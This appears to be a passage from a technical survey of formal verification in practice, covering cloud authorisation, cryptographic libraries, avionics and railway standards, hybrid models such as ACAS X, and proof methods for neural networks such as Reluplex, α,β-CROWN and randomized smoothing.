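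*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that Zelkova now runs a billion times a day. Torlak built a similar analysis for Cedar, a newer policy language from Amazon, and proved that its translation into formulas is correct. If the analysis finds no counterexample, none exists, and every counterexample it reports is a request that could really occur. The proof assumes that the solver is correct. It took about 660 hours to build the framework and prove it correct, after which Torlak could add five analyses and their proofs in one working day.

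### A proved model and a tested program

A correct analysis of policies is of little use if the program that enforces them has a bug. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) describe in *How We Built Cedar* how Amazon checks Cedar's enforcement program. They wrote a model of it in Lean that is about 1,700 lines long, while the Rust program that customers use has 15,700. They proved, for example, that the model refuses a request if any policy forbids it, whatever the other policies allow. A test program generates random policies and requests and compares the model's answers with the Rust program's. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, reports about 100 million comparisons a night.

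Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found another 21. One of the four made the policy validator run forever on certain inputs, which the random tests had never produced. The tests showed that the Rust program accepted an internet address format that the model rejected.

The random tests also missed bugs in the Rust program. Some malformed policies crashed the parser, but the test program generated only well-formed ones. Another bug was in the operator that checks whether someone belongs to a group, where a mistake could give the wrong person access. Disselkoen and colleagues accepted testing, which is weaker than proof, because they thought the tools for proving Rust code directly weren't good enough yet.

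Amazon has formally verified the code of its main authorisation engine, which handles a billion requests a second. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years rewriting the engine in Dafny and translating the result into Java, as they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*. Customers depended on how the old engine behaved, so the specification had to reproduce that behaviour exactly. The team ran both engines on live requests and compared their answers. Early versions sometimes gave different answers because the specification had missed some subtlety of the old engine. The final version gave the same answers as the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic, and replaced it in 2024. The new engine is three times faster.

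### Encryption libraries

People want a guarantee that an encryption library computes the function that the standard defines, never crashes or misuses memory, and does not reveal secrets through its running time.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) proves the first two for 16,700 lines of Rust in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows uses. Some of this code is still experimental, but according to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, preview versions of Windows already run the verified code for two standards. One is ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

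Ho and colleagues copied the pseudocode of each standard into Lean, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They also ran the Lean version on official test examples. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and AI agents write the proofs that the translated code matches the standard. The Lean development has 237,000 lines.

One simplified function shows what such a theorem covers. ML-KEM needs remainders after division by 3329, and for x below 2 × 3329 the function finds them without dividing by 3329:

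q = 1,290,168·x / 2³², rounded down

remainder = x − 3329·q

Dividing by 2³² only requires dropping the low 32 bits. The constant 1,290,168 is 2³²/3329 rounded up. If x is 5,000, q is 1 and the remainder is 1,671. The theorem is that for every x below 6,658, the result is correct and no step overflows.

Avoiding division also helps to keep secrets, because some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Several implementations of Kyber, now called ML-KEM, divided secret numbers by 3329, and an attacker who measured the time could recover the private key. Bhargavan, Kiefer and Tamvada report in *Verified ML-KEM (Kyber) in Rust* (2024) that their work on a verified version helped uncover this bug.

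The SymCrypt proofs don't cover timing. SymCrypt's programmers try to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets, and Microsoft then tests the compiled programs for leaks. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler, Aeneas and the hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions are correct. They show that the code implements ML-KEM, but they don't show that ML-KEM is hard to break.

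Verifying one component of ML-KEM originally took Ho and colleagues about six months. An agent can now specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. The code the team has verified is slightly longer than the main components of Cedar, so verifying a Rust program of that size is now feasible. However, cryptographic code is relatively easy to verify, and Aeneas can't handle concurrent programs.

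### Noise that protects privacy

Suppose the building's manager publishes how many people came in each day but doesn't want to reveal whether any particular person did. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to the count. It requires that adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published number by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and for ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11.

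Rounding errors can break this guarantee by making some published number possible only if a certain person came in, so anyone who sees that number knows that they did. Checking the average and spread of the noise would not reveal the problem.

SampCert is a library that generates such noise as whole numbers. According to Lean's slides, it includes more than 12,000 lines of proof that the noise has the right distribution. Amazon uses SampCert in AWS Clean Rooms, a service in which companies analyse data together. The tool that turns the Lean code into the deployed program has not been proved correct, so it is part of the trusted base.

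### A helicopter under attack

In 2012, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to find out whether proofs help against people trying to break in. At the start, a team of hired attackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter drone. Engineers then rebuilt the software on the drone and on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

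On the helicopter, they used the verified seL4 kernel to keep programs in separate compartments. They also proved properties of the system's architecture, such as which parts can send messages to which others, and wrote new code in languages that rule out common memory errors. They left some software unverified, such as the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux in its own compartment.

The attackers then had six weeks with the helicopter's system. They had the source code and full control of the camera's compartment, which is more than a real attacker could expect. They failed to break out of the compartment or interfere with the flight controls.

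This is strong evidence that the rebuilt system was much harder to attack. But the programme didn't test the same design without proofs. Separate compartments and safer languages would have helped anyway, so it's unclear how much the proofs contributed.

### Who pays and who decides

Intel, Amazon and Microsoft each pay for their own proofs and decide whether those proofs are good enough. Outsiders can rerun the published proofs for Cedar and for SymCrypt's ML-KEM, but they have to rely on Intel's own account of the Core i7 proofs.

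| Field | Source of the specification | Usual method | Who pays | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | arithmetic standards, processor manuals and earlier designs | equivalence checking and symbolic simulation | the chip maker | proofs rerun whenever the design changes, plus whole-chip tests |
| Cloud services | the policy language, or the behaviour of the old system | SMT solvers, and proofs about a model or the code itself | the cloud provider | proofs, plus matching answers on random or live requests |
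| Cryptography and privacy | published standards and mathematical definitions | proofs about the code in a proof assistant | the company that owns or uses the library | proofs that a kernel has checked, official test examples and separate tests for timing leaks |
| Security-critical devices | the designers' rules about which parts must stay separate | a verified kernel, proofs about the architecture and safer languages | the government, in the case of HACMS | proofs, plus the failure of hired attackers |

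## Aircraft, railways, cars and physical plant

Intel and Amazon can decide for themselves that a proof is good enough, but Airbus has to persuade a regulator, and so do the builders of railways and nuclear plants. Test flights can't provide enough evidence, because a software failure that could destroy an aircraft must not contribute to an accident more than about once in a billion flight hours, and one aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years to log that many. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues write in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that aviation rules concentrate on how developers work because the usual methods can't show that the finished program has no errors. A proof can show something about the program itself, but it saves money only if the regulator accepts it in place of other work.

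### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, issued in 2011, is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. According to the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following it is one acceptable way to get software approved, though not the only one. The amount of work depends on the harm that a failure could do. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics, gives the number of objectives for each level:

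| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | hazardous | 69 |
| C | major | 62 |
| D | minor | 26 |
| E | no effect on safety | 0 |

Developers write "high-level requirements" for the software and break them down into "low-level requirements", which are detailed enough to program from. Both are specifications in the sense used here. Developers then test the compiled program against both sets and measure how much of the code the tests run.

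At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The lock circuit (c ∨ m) ∧ ¬l, which opens the door for a code or a card except during a lockout, has eight combinations of inputs, but four tests are enough: a code alone, a card alone, neither, and a code during a lockout. These would catch a program that ignores the lockout when someone enters a valid code, but not the lock's faulty counter, because that fault depends on a number rather than on which conditions hold.

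Even so, the safety record is good. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that since the previous version of the standard came out in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. Errors in aircraft in service tend to be in the requirements. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit this pattern. The software that pushed the nose down did what its designers had specified, but they had let it rely on a single sensor.

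This record is expensive to achieve. Moy and Ledinot cite an estimate that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

### How DO-333 lets proof replace tests

DO-333 is a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, DO-333 allows proofs to replace all tests of the compiled program except those that show it works with the actual hardware. The analysis has to be sound.

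Measuring which lines the tests ran makes no sense if there are no tests. Moy and Ledinot describe four activities that take its place:

- *Cover.* Developers prove every requirement and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- *Complete.* They show that the requirements define an output for every input, much as an engineer checks a table for missing cases. This doesn't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.
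- *Data flow.* They show that each output depends only on the inputs it should depend on.
- *Extraneous code.* They look for code that no requirement calls for. Part of this remains a manual review, because no sound tool can find all such code without raising too many false alarms.

Developers who prove properties of the source code also have to inspect the compiler's output or use a proved compiler such as CompCert.

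### Proof in place of unit tests at Airbus

In 2002, long before DO-333, Airbus began to replace some of its unit tests, which check one function at a time, with proofs. An engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each C function, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. Airbus used this method, called *unit proof*, for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. The 2011 slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* say that persuading the authorities to accept it for the A380 was apparently not trivial.

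Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs after a change. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues describe a later version of the process that could handle about 90% of the code. About 90% of the proofs were automatic once someone had written the loop invariants. Airbus had not reached its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but Brahmi and colleagues were confident of reaching 50%.

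Unit proof checks each function separately, so it can miss a mistake in how one function uses another. Airbus still tests the assembled program on the real hardware. Souyris and colleagues point out that these tests also find faults in the hardware, which is often as new as the software.

Dassault Aviation, which makes business jets, used proof to show that abnormal inputs can't violate a few hundred conditions in its flight control software, a check that engineers had previously done by hand. The proof took about a person-month to set up and then saved about a person-month at every release, so it saved time overall only from the second release onward.

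### From 467 alarms to none

Airbus also uses Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, to prove that programs never divide by zero, overflow or read outside an array's bounds. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, Astrée proved this in 2003 for the A340's main flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, in 80 minutes. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that analysing the A380's flight control code took 14 hours and produced no false alarms.

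Getting to zero can take work. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe the analysis of a control program of about 200,000 lines, in which each run took six hours:

1. The first run gave 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used piece of code, for which Astrée widened its intervals too early. Astrée's developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327.
2. Many of the others came from a function that looks up values in a table and divides by the gap between neighbouring entries. Astrée had merged all the entries into one interval, so it couldn't rule out a gap of zero. An engineer told it to analyse each position separately, and 11 alarms remained.
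3. At least one of the 11 was genuine. The program checked that two hardware registers held large enough numbers, then read them again and divided by their sum. The registers could have changed to zero in between.

Delmas and Souyris report that engineers eventually reduced the number to zero. A tester would have had to change both registers between two neighbouring instructions to trigger the division by zero.

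Programs whose tasks interrupt one another can be harder to analyse. ANR, the French research funding agency, describes a version of Astrée for them. After four years of work it could analyse an Airbus program of 1.6 million lines, but it still raised many alarms. Freedom from run-time errors is also a modest property. The braking logic in the Warsaw accident could have passed the same analysis, because keeping the reversers from deploying isn't a run-time error.

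### Line 14 of the Paris metro

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, turned to proof after concerns about the safety of software for the RER A suburban line. Bonvoisin (2017) recalls in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* that engineers had already written over 60,000 lines of code when these concerns led them to model the finished code formally. For the driverless line 14, they started with a formal specification and used the *B method* to develop the program from it.

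In B, an engineer describes the system's state, an invariant and the operations that change the state. Suppose a station has doors along the platform edge that may be open only while a train is standing there:

- Invariant: open ⇒ stopped
- Operation "depart": stopped := false

Atelier B, the tool that supports the method, generates a *proof obligation* for each operation, a formula that must be true for the operation to preserve the invariant. In this case the obligation is (open ⇒ stopped) ⇒ (open ⇒ false), which fails if the doors are open, so the engineer has to add the precondition that the doors are closed. Later refinements replace abstract operations with detailed ones, and each produces more obligations. The last refinement is close enough to a program that a translator can turn it into Ada.

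Lecomte (2007), in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, and a mailing-list post titled *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures* give these figures for line 14:

| | |
|---|---|
| Lines of B | over 110,000 |
| Lines of Ada produced | 86,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Proved automatically | 91.9% |
| Work on the rest | 7.1 person-months |
| Errors found between the end of the proofs and 2007 | none |

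The remaining 8.1% amounts to about 2,250 proofs, or roughly 16 per working day, so most must have been short. They cover only the safety-critical functions. Lecomte works for ClearSy, which sells Atelier B and has an interest in a favorable account. But the line opened in 1998, and a safety fault on a busy driverless metro would be hard to hide. ClearSy's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reported that the software was still in use.

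Lecomte also describes a project whose hard part was outside the program. RATP wanted platform doors on line 13 but could not modify the trains, so the controller had to infer from infrared, radar and other sensors that a train had stopped and opened its doors. The B model assumed that the sensors worked. A separate team estimated how often disturbances would make the sensors give wrong readings, and checked its estimates during an eight-month trial on three platforms.

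The controller handled about 96,000 trains in the trial without a fault, which shows with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about one in 32,000 trains. RATP needed far stronger assurance, so the approval had to depend mainly on the proof and the sensor analysis.

The railway authorities accept proofs in place of unit tests if a qualified tool translates the B model into code. The line 13 controller's safety certificate required programmers to enter the code through a graphical editor, so the project had no such tool and the programmers had to write unit tests.

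The current European standard for railway software is EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023. EN 50128 set four safety integrity levels and "highly recommended" formal methods for the top two. EN 50716 still recommends techniques by level. Developers can choose other techniques, but they must convince an independent assessor that the combination is adequate.

### Cars, medical devices and nuclear plant

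Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, notes that the car standard ISO 26262 also recommends formal methods. This recommendation is weaker than the one for tests based on the requirements, which the standard highly recommends at all four of its levels, A to D. The standard recommends formal verification of software units only at C and D, the most demanding levels, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B.

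The assessor can work for the car maker if their department is independent. In the United States, makers certify their own cars. A car also contains software from many suppliers, who update it often. A maker therefore has less to gain from a proof than Airbus, which can use one to satisfy a regulator. Proof in cars is mostly limited to small shared components and automatic checks for run-time errors.

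For medical devices, IEC 62304 requires the maker to analyse risks, write down requirements and verify the software, but leaves the choice of methods to the maker. It requires more work for software that could cause serious injury. Researchers have proved properties of infusion pumps, such as that they never deliver more than the set dose. The satisfaction argument is harder because whether an insulin dose is safe depends on what the patient has eaten and how their body responds, which engineers cannot specify as precisely as a lift's coasting distance. Makers support that part of the argument with clinical evidence.

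Nuclear regulators care most about the system that shuts down the reactor. The standard for its software, IEC 60880, doesn't require a proof. Engineers who have used formal methods have often used them as an independent check on finished code, as at Darlington. For Sizewell B in England, analysts used the MALPAS tool to compare about 100,000 lines of code with their specification. The plant also has a second shutdown system that contains no software, in case the first one fails.

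### Proofs about things that move

A proof about a train's program can show that it applies the brakes at the right moment, but proving that the train stops in time also requires a model of its motion. A *hybrid model* combines the two, describing the program as a series of steps and using differential equations for the motion between them.

Suppose a train is d metres from a red signal and moves at v metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second. At least every half second, the controller chooses either to brake or to accelerate at 0.5 m/s². Between those choices,

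d′ = −v and v′ = a

where the prime means "rate of change" and a is −1 or 0.5. The train needs v²/2 metres to stop, so a good candidate for an invariant is d ≥ v²/2.

- *While the train brakes*, d − v²/2 changes at the rate −v − v·(−1) = 0. If it was at least zero before, it stays at least zero until the train stops.
- *While the train accelerates*, d − v²/2 shrinks. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the invariant will still hold half a second later. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the train covers 15.1 metres in that half second and reaches 30.25 m/s, from which it needs 457.5 metres to stop. So the controller may accelerate only if the signal is at least 472.6 metres away.

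This argument covers all of the infinitely many speeds and distances, and it doesn't require solving the equations that describe the braking. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid models, can check such proofs. The braking rate is an assumption about the environment. If wet leaves on the rails halve the rate, a train at 30 m/s needs 900 metres to stop and will pass the signal.

### The ACAS X proof

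The FAA developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS II as the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers used an optimisation program to score each possible piece of advice in each situation. This produced tables too large for any reviewer to check by reading.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out a condition for each kind of advice under which it is safe, and used KeYmaera to prove that condition correct in a hybrid model. "Safe" means that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The researchers then compared the conditions with the advice in the ACAS X tables.

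In a simplified example of such a condition, two aircraft flying level at the same height approach each other at 1,000 feet per second, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft is 100 feet higher after about 10.6 seconds. The advice is safe only if the aircraft are at least 500 feet apart horizontally by then, so they must be at least about 11,000 feet apart when the pilot receives it.

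The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 situations. The advice was safe in 97.7% of them and conflicted with the proved conditions in about 15 billion. In one example, ACAS X told the pilot not to climb, and continuing to follow that advice would have led to a near-collision. ACAS X updates its advice constantly, so a later instruction might still prevent the collision. Jeannin and colleagues extended their conditions to account for such corrections.

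The remaining 2.3% isn't a probability of collision, since the count gives rare situations the same weight as common ones. Its value is that it gave the developers, who worked with Jeannin's team, a list of specific situations to examine. The proof also assumes that pilots follow the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite. (Researchers have since replaced the tables of a version for drones, ACAS Xu, with neural networks.)

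### Why a beam can have a safety margin

Civil engineers calculate the stresses in a model of a bridge and then make the bridge stronger than the calculation requires, rather than proving that it will stand. If a beam has to carry 10 tonnes, they might choose one that should carry 15, which is a *safety factor* of 1.5. The beam will then still hold if the load is 20% higher than expected (10 × 1.2 = 12 tonnes) and the steel is 20% weaker (15 × 0.8 = 12 tonnes).

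Control engineers use margins too. The *gain margin* is the factor by which a system's response can strengthen before the system becomes unstable. Suppose a drone's controller corrects half of its height error at each step, so that an error of 8 metres becomes 4, then 2, then 1. If the motors respond 20% more strongly than expected, each step corrects 60% of the error and the drone still settles. The response would have to be more than four times as strong before each correction overshot by more than the error it was correcting, so the gain margin is four.

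These margins work because the response is continuous, so a small error in the model, the load or the material causes only a small error in the result. A large enough margin can therefore absorb many errors that nobody has identified. Continuity also makes tests far more informative, because one test can cover a whole range of loads. In simple bending, a beam that holds 15 tonnes will hold every smaller load in the same place.

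Regulations require an aircraft wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In a 2006 test, the A380's wing broke at about 1.45 times that load. Airbus had slightly overestimated the wing's strength in its calculations, so it reinforced the wing.

A program has no such continuity. The keypad lock stores its limit of five wrong codes as 00000101. Changing the first bit makes this 10000101, or 133, so an intruder gets 133 guesses instead of 5. Testing the faulty counter with 255 wrong codes doesn't show what happens on the 256th. A comparison between two numbers also can't be made 1.5 times as strong.

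Spare copies of a computer protect against a broken component but not against a mistake in the program they all run. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 because a number was too large for the space its program had reserved. The backup computer ran the same program and had already failed in the same way.

The contrast has exceptions on both sides. A slender column can buckle suddenly, and a bridge can resonate in the wind, so structural engineers check for both separately. Some properties of programs, such as running time and memory use, do allow margins. Airbus uses analysis tools to calculate upper bounds on both, and engineers can leave room above those bounds.

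For a system that moves, engineers can combine testing with proof. If tests show that a train's brakes always achieve a deceleration of at least 1.3 m/s², they can assume 1 m/s² in the proof. The margin protects against variations in the brakes and rails, and the proof covers the program's decisions.

| Field | What engineers model | What they prove | What they test | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
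| Aircraft software | C code and the specification of each function | no run-time errors, and that functions meet their specifications | the assembled program on real hardware | an aviation regulator such as the FAA or EASA |
| Railways | the safety functions, from specification to code | that every step preserves the safety invariants | sensors, hardware and the complete system | an independent assessor and the railway authority |
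| Cars | selected software components | mostly the absence of run-time errors | nearly everything else | the maker's independent assessor, plus a government authority where the law requires approval |
| Medical devices | the device's control logic | occasionally, limits such as a maximum dose | the software, the device and its effect on patients | a medical regulator |
| Nuclear plant | the shutdown software | sometimes, that finished code matches its specification | the shutdown system, alongside a second one of a different design | the nuclear regulator |
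| Collision avoidance (ACAS X) | the advice and the motion of both aircraft | the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe | simulated encounters and flights | an aviation regulator |
| Structures and control loops | loads, materials and the response to disturbances | usually nothing formal, since engineers calculate and add a margin | samples, prototypes and finished structures | building authorities or the regulator for the product |

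## Proving properties of trained neural networks

The table of advice for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, takes up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks that give much the same advice and fit into less than 3 MB. A neural network is a *learned component*, meaning its behaviour comes from training and not from written rules. A reviewer learns almost nothing from reading its program, which just multiplies and adds thousands of numbers set by training. But those numbers don't change after training, so the finished network is a fixed formula that people can prove things about.

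The formula consists of small calculations called units, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

The property to prove is usually that, for every input in a given region, the output stays in a given set. For a drone, the region might contain every situation in which another aircraft is directly ahead, and the property is that the network never outputs the advice "clear of conflict". For a network that labels pictures, a common property is *local robustness*. For a photograph that the network labels "cat", this means that the score for "cat" stays above all the other scores as long as no pixel changes by more than some small amount ε. This covers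 an enormous number of pictures, but they are all close to one photograph.

### Bounds and splitting

Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

Someone wants to prove that the output is never more than 1.5. The cheapest method is *bound propagation*, which works out a range for each value, layer by layer. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, the first unit lies between 0 and 1. So does the second, and the sum is therefore at most 2. This is true but too weak. The first unit reaches 1 only if x = 1 and y = 0, and the second only if it's the other way round, but the ranges don't record that. (The interval analysis of the program that copied a list in reverse had the same weakness.)

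*Splitting* fixes this by treating two cases separately:

- If x ≥ y, the first unit is x − y and the second is 0. The output is x − y, which is at most 1.
- If x < y, the first unit is 0 and the second is y − x. The output is y − x, which is also at most 1.

So the output is never more than 1. Splitting helps because once the sign of a unit's input is known, its ReLU reduces to a linear function.

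A unit is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative somewhere in the region. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The example needs only two cases instead of four because the inputs to its two units always have opposite signs. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Reluplex and the drone networks

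Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that earlier tools could handle only very small networks, such as ones with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Their tool, Reluplex, extends the *simplex method*, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with a guess and repeatedly repairs values that are out of range. Reluplex also lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, and repairs the inconsistency later.

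One of their examples is the network above with y fixed at 0. The task is to find an x between 0 and 1 that makes the output at least 0.5:

1. Every value starts at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so the first unit's output has to rise to 0.5.
3. The first unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises that to 0.5 as well.
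4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should. Everything now fits.

Reluplex found the answer without splitting any units. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times, and it tightens the ranges as it goes. In the drone networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to decide all the others.

There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height. Each takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and produces a score for each of five pieces of advice. The lowest score wins. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these:

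| Situation | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is far away and much slower | the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 2.7 hours per proof on average |
| Similar to the previous one | "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 8 minutes for the proof, 23 hours for the 35 counterexamples |
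| The other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | the network never advises "clear of conflict" | both proved for 42 networks | 11 and 5 minutes per proof on average |
| The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | the network advises "strong right" | proved for the 1 network tested | 5.4 hours |
| The aircraft are far apart in height | the network never advises a strong turn | no answer for the 1 network tested | |
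| The aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left" | the network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | false for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The slowest proof took 50 hours. The last counterexample in the table revealed a real fault, since the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and its developers planned to retrain it. But the 35 counterexamples to the second property were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so once they have advised a turn, they may keep advising one even when the other aircraft is far away. The fault was in the property, as often happens when verifying conventional programs.

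These results were a large step forward in 2017. Given four hours per property, general-purpose SMT solvers had failed on nearly all of eight much simpler properties of two of the networks, while Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds on each. However, Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say their checks on the rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

They also proved that no method is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression

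1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 if "a or b or not c" is true, and 0 otherwise. A formula with n such clauses becomes a network that adds up n such expressions. The output reaches n exactly if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, so anyone who could always tell quickly whether the output stays below n could also solve this logical problem quickly. (A few more units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.) Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula of this kind, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result is about the worst case, however. SAT solvers cope with many huge formulas, and network verifiers can similarly do well on networks that people actually use.

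### Linear bounds

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Interval bounds replace each unit by a pair of numbers and forget where they came from. *Linear bounds* keep the connection to the inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve.

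In the example, both units have l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper bound is (z + 1)/2. Adding the two gives

(x − y + 1)/2 + (y − x + 1)/2 = 1

The x and y cancel, and the output is at most 1 without any splitting.

The choice of the slope α affects the lower bound. If the first unit has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, the lower bound on the output is x − y, which can be as low as −1. If both have the same slope, x and y cancel again and the bound is 0, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much like the way people train networks.

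The β in its name refers to splitting. In the case x ≥ y, the output is x − y. A lower bound computed over the whole square of inputs is −1, because the square includes points with x < y, which don't belong to this case. Within the case, x − y is never negative, so subtracting β(x − y), for any β ≥ 0, can only lower the expression or leave it the same. With β = 1 the expression becomes 0, and the lower bound rises to 0. The verifier can therefore use the split while still calculating over a simple box, which graphics processors do very fast.

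Linear bounds alone are often not enough. If the network has a third unit, ReLU(x + y − 1), whose value is added to the output, the true maximum is still 1:

| Method | Upper bound on the output |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 3 |
| Linear bounds | 2 |
| Linear bounds, split on the sign of x − y | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, split on the signs of x − y and x + y − 1 | 1 |

*Branch and bound* combines the two methods. It calculates bounds, stops if they prove the property, and otherwise splits a unit and tries again on each half. If the goal is 1.5, it stops after one split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools all work roughly this way.

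### Training networks that are easier to verify

Ordinary training adjusts a network to label its example pictures correctly, which does little to keep the bounds tight. *Certified training* also calculates interval bounds on the network's scores for all the slightly altered versions of each picture, and adjusts the weights to improve the worst score those bounds allow. Recent methods combine this with ordinary attacks, which search for one altered picture that the network gets wrong.

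The results below are for networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. "Proved robust" means that α,β-CROWN proved within 1,000 seconds that the network labels a picture correctly under every allowed change.

| Pictures and allowed change per pixel | Network | Labelled correctly | Proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
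| CIFAR-10, 2/255 of the full range | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained to be provably robust to small changes in their input are less accurate than normally trained networks, which label over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Most people would not notice a change of 8/255 in a pixel.

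The first two rows also show that a certified percentage depends on the verifier as well as the network. The wider network may be more robust than the standard one despite its lower certified percentage, because if all the unfinished proofs succeeded, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Konstantin Kaulen, who supplied these networks to the competition, argues that verification is becoming the bottleneck, because better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the guarantee in a reasonable time.

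### Adding noise to get a guarantee

*Randomized smoothing* avoids looking inside the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier from any existing one. To label a picture, the new classifier adds random noise to every pixel and runs the old classifier on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

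Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the old classifier labels the noisy picture "cat" with probability p, which is more than a half. The new classifier then gives the label "cat" to every picture within the distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, and R is about 1.16. That is enough to cover any change to a single colour value, or a change of 25/255 to each of 100 values.

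The formula comes from working out how bad the old classifier could possibly be. If someone moves the picture by a distance d, the cloud of noisy pictures moves with it, but for a small d the two clouds largely overlap. The most harmful classifier that still says "cat" with probability p has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. For that classifier, the probability of "cat" after the move is

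Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below a given value. With the numbers above, the probability falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at a distance of 1, and to 50% at about 1.16. Any other classifier with the same p does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier than p.

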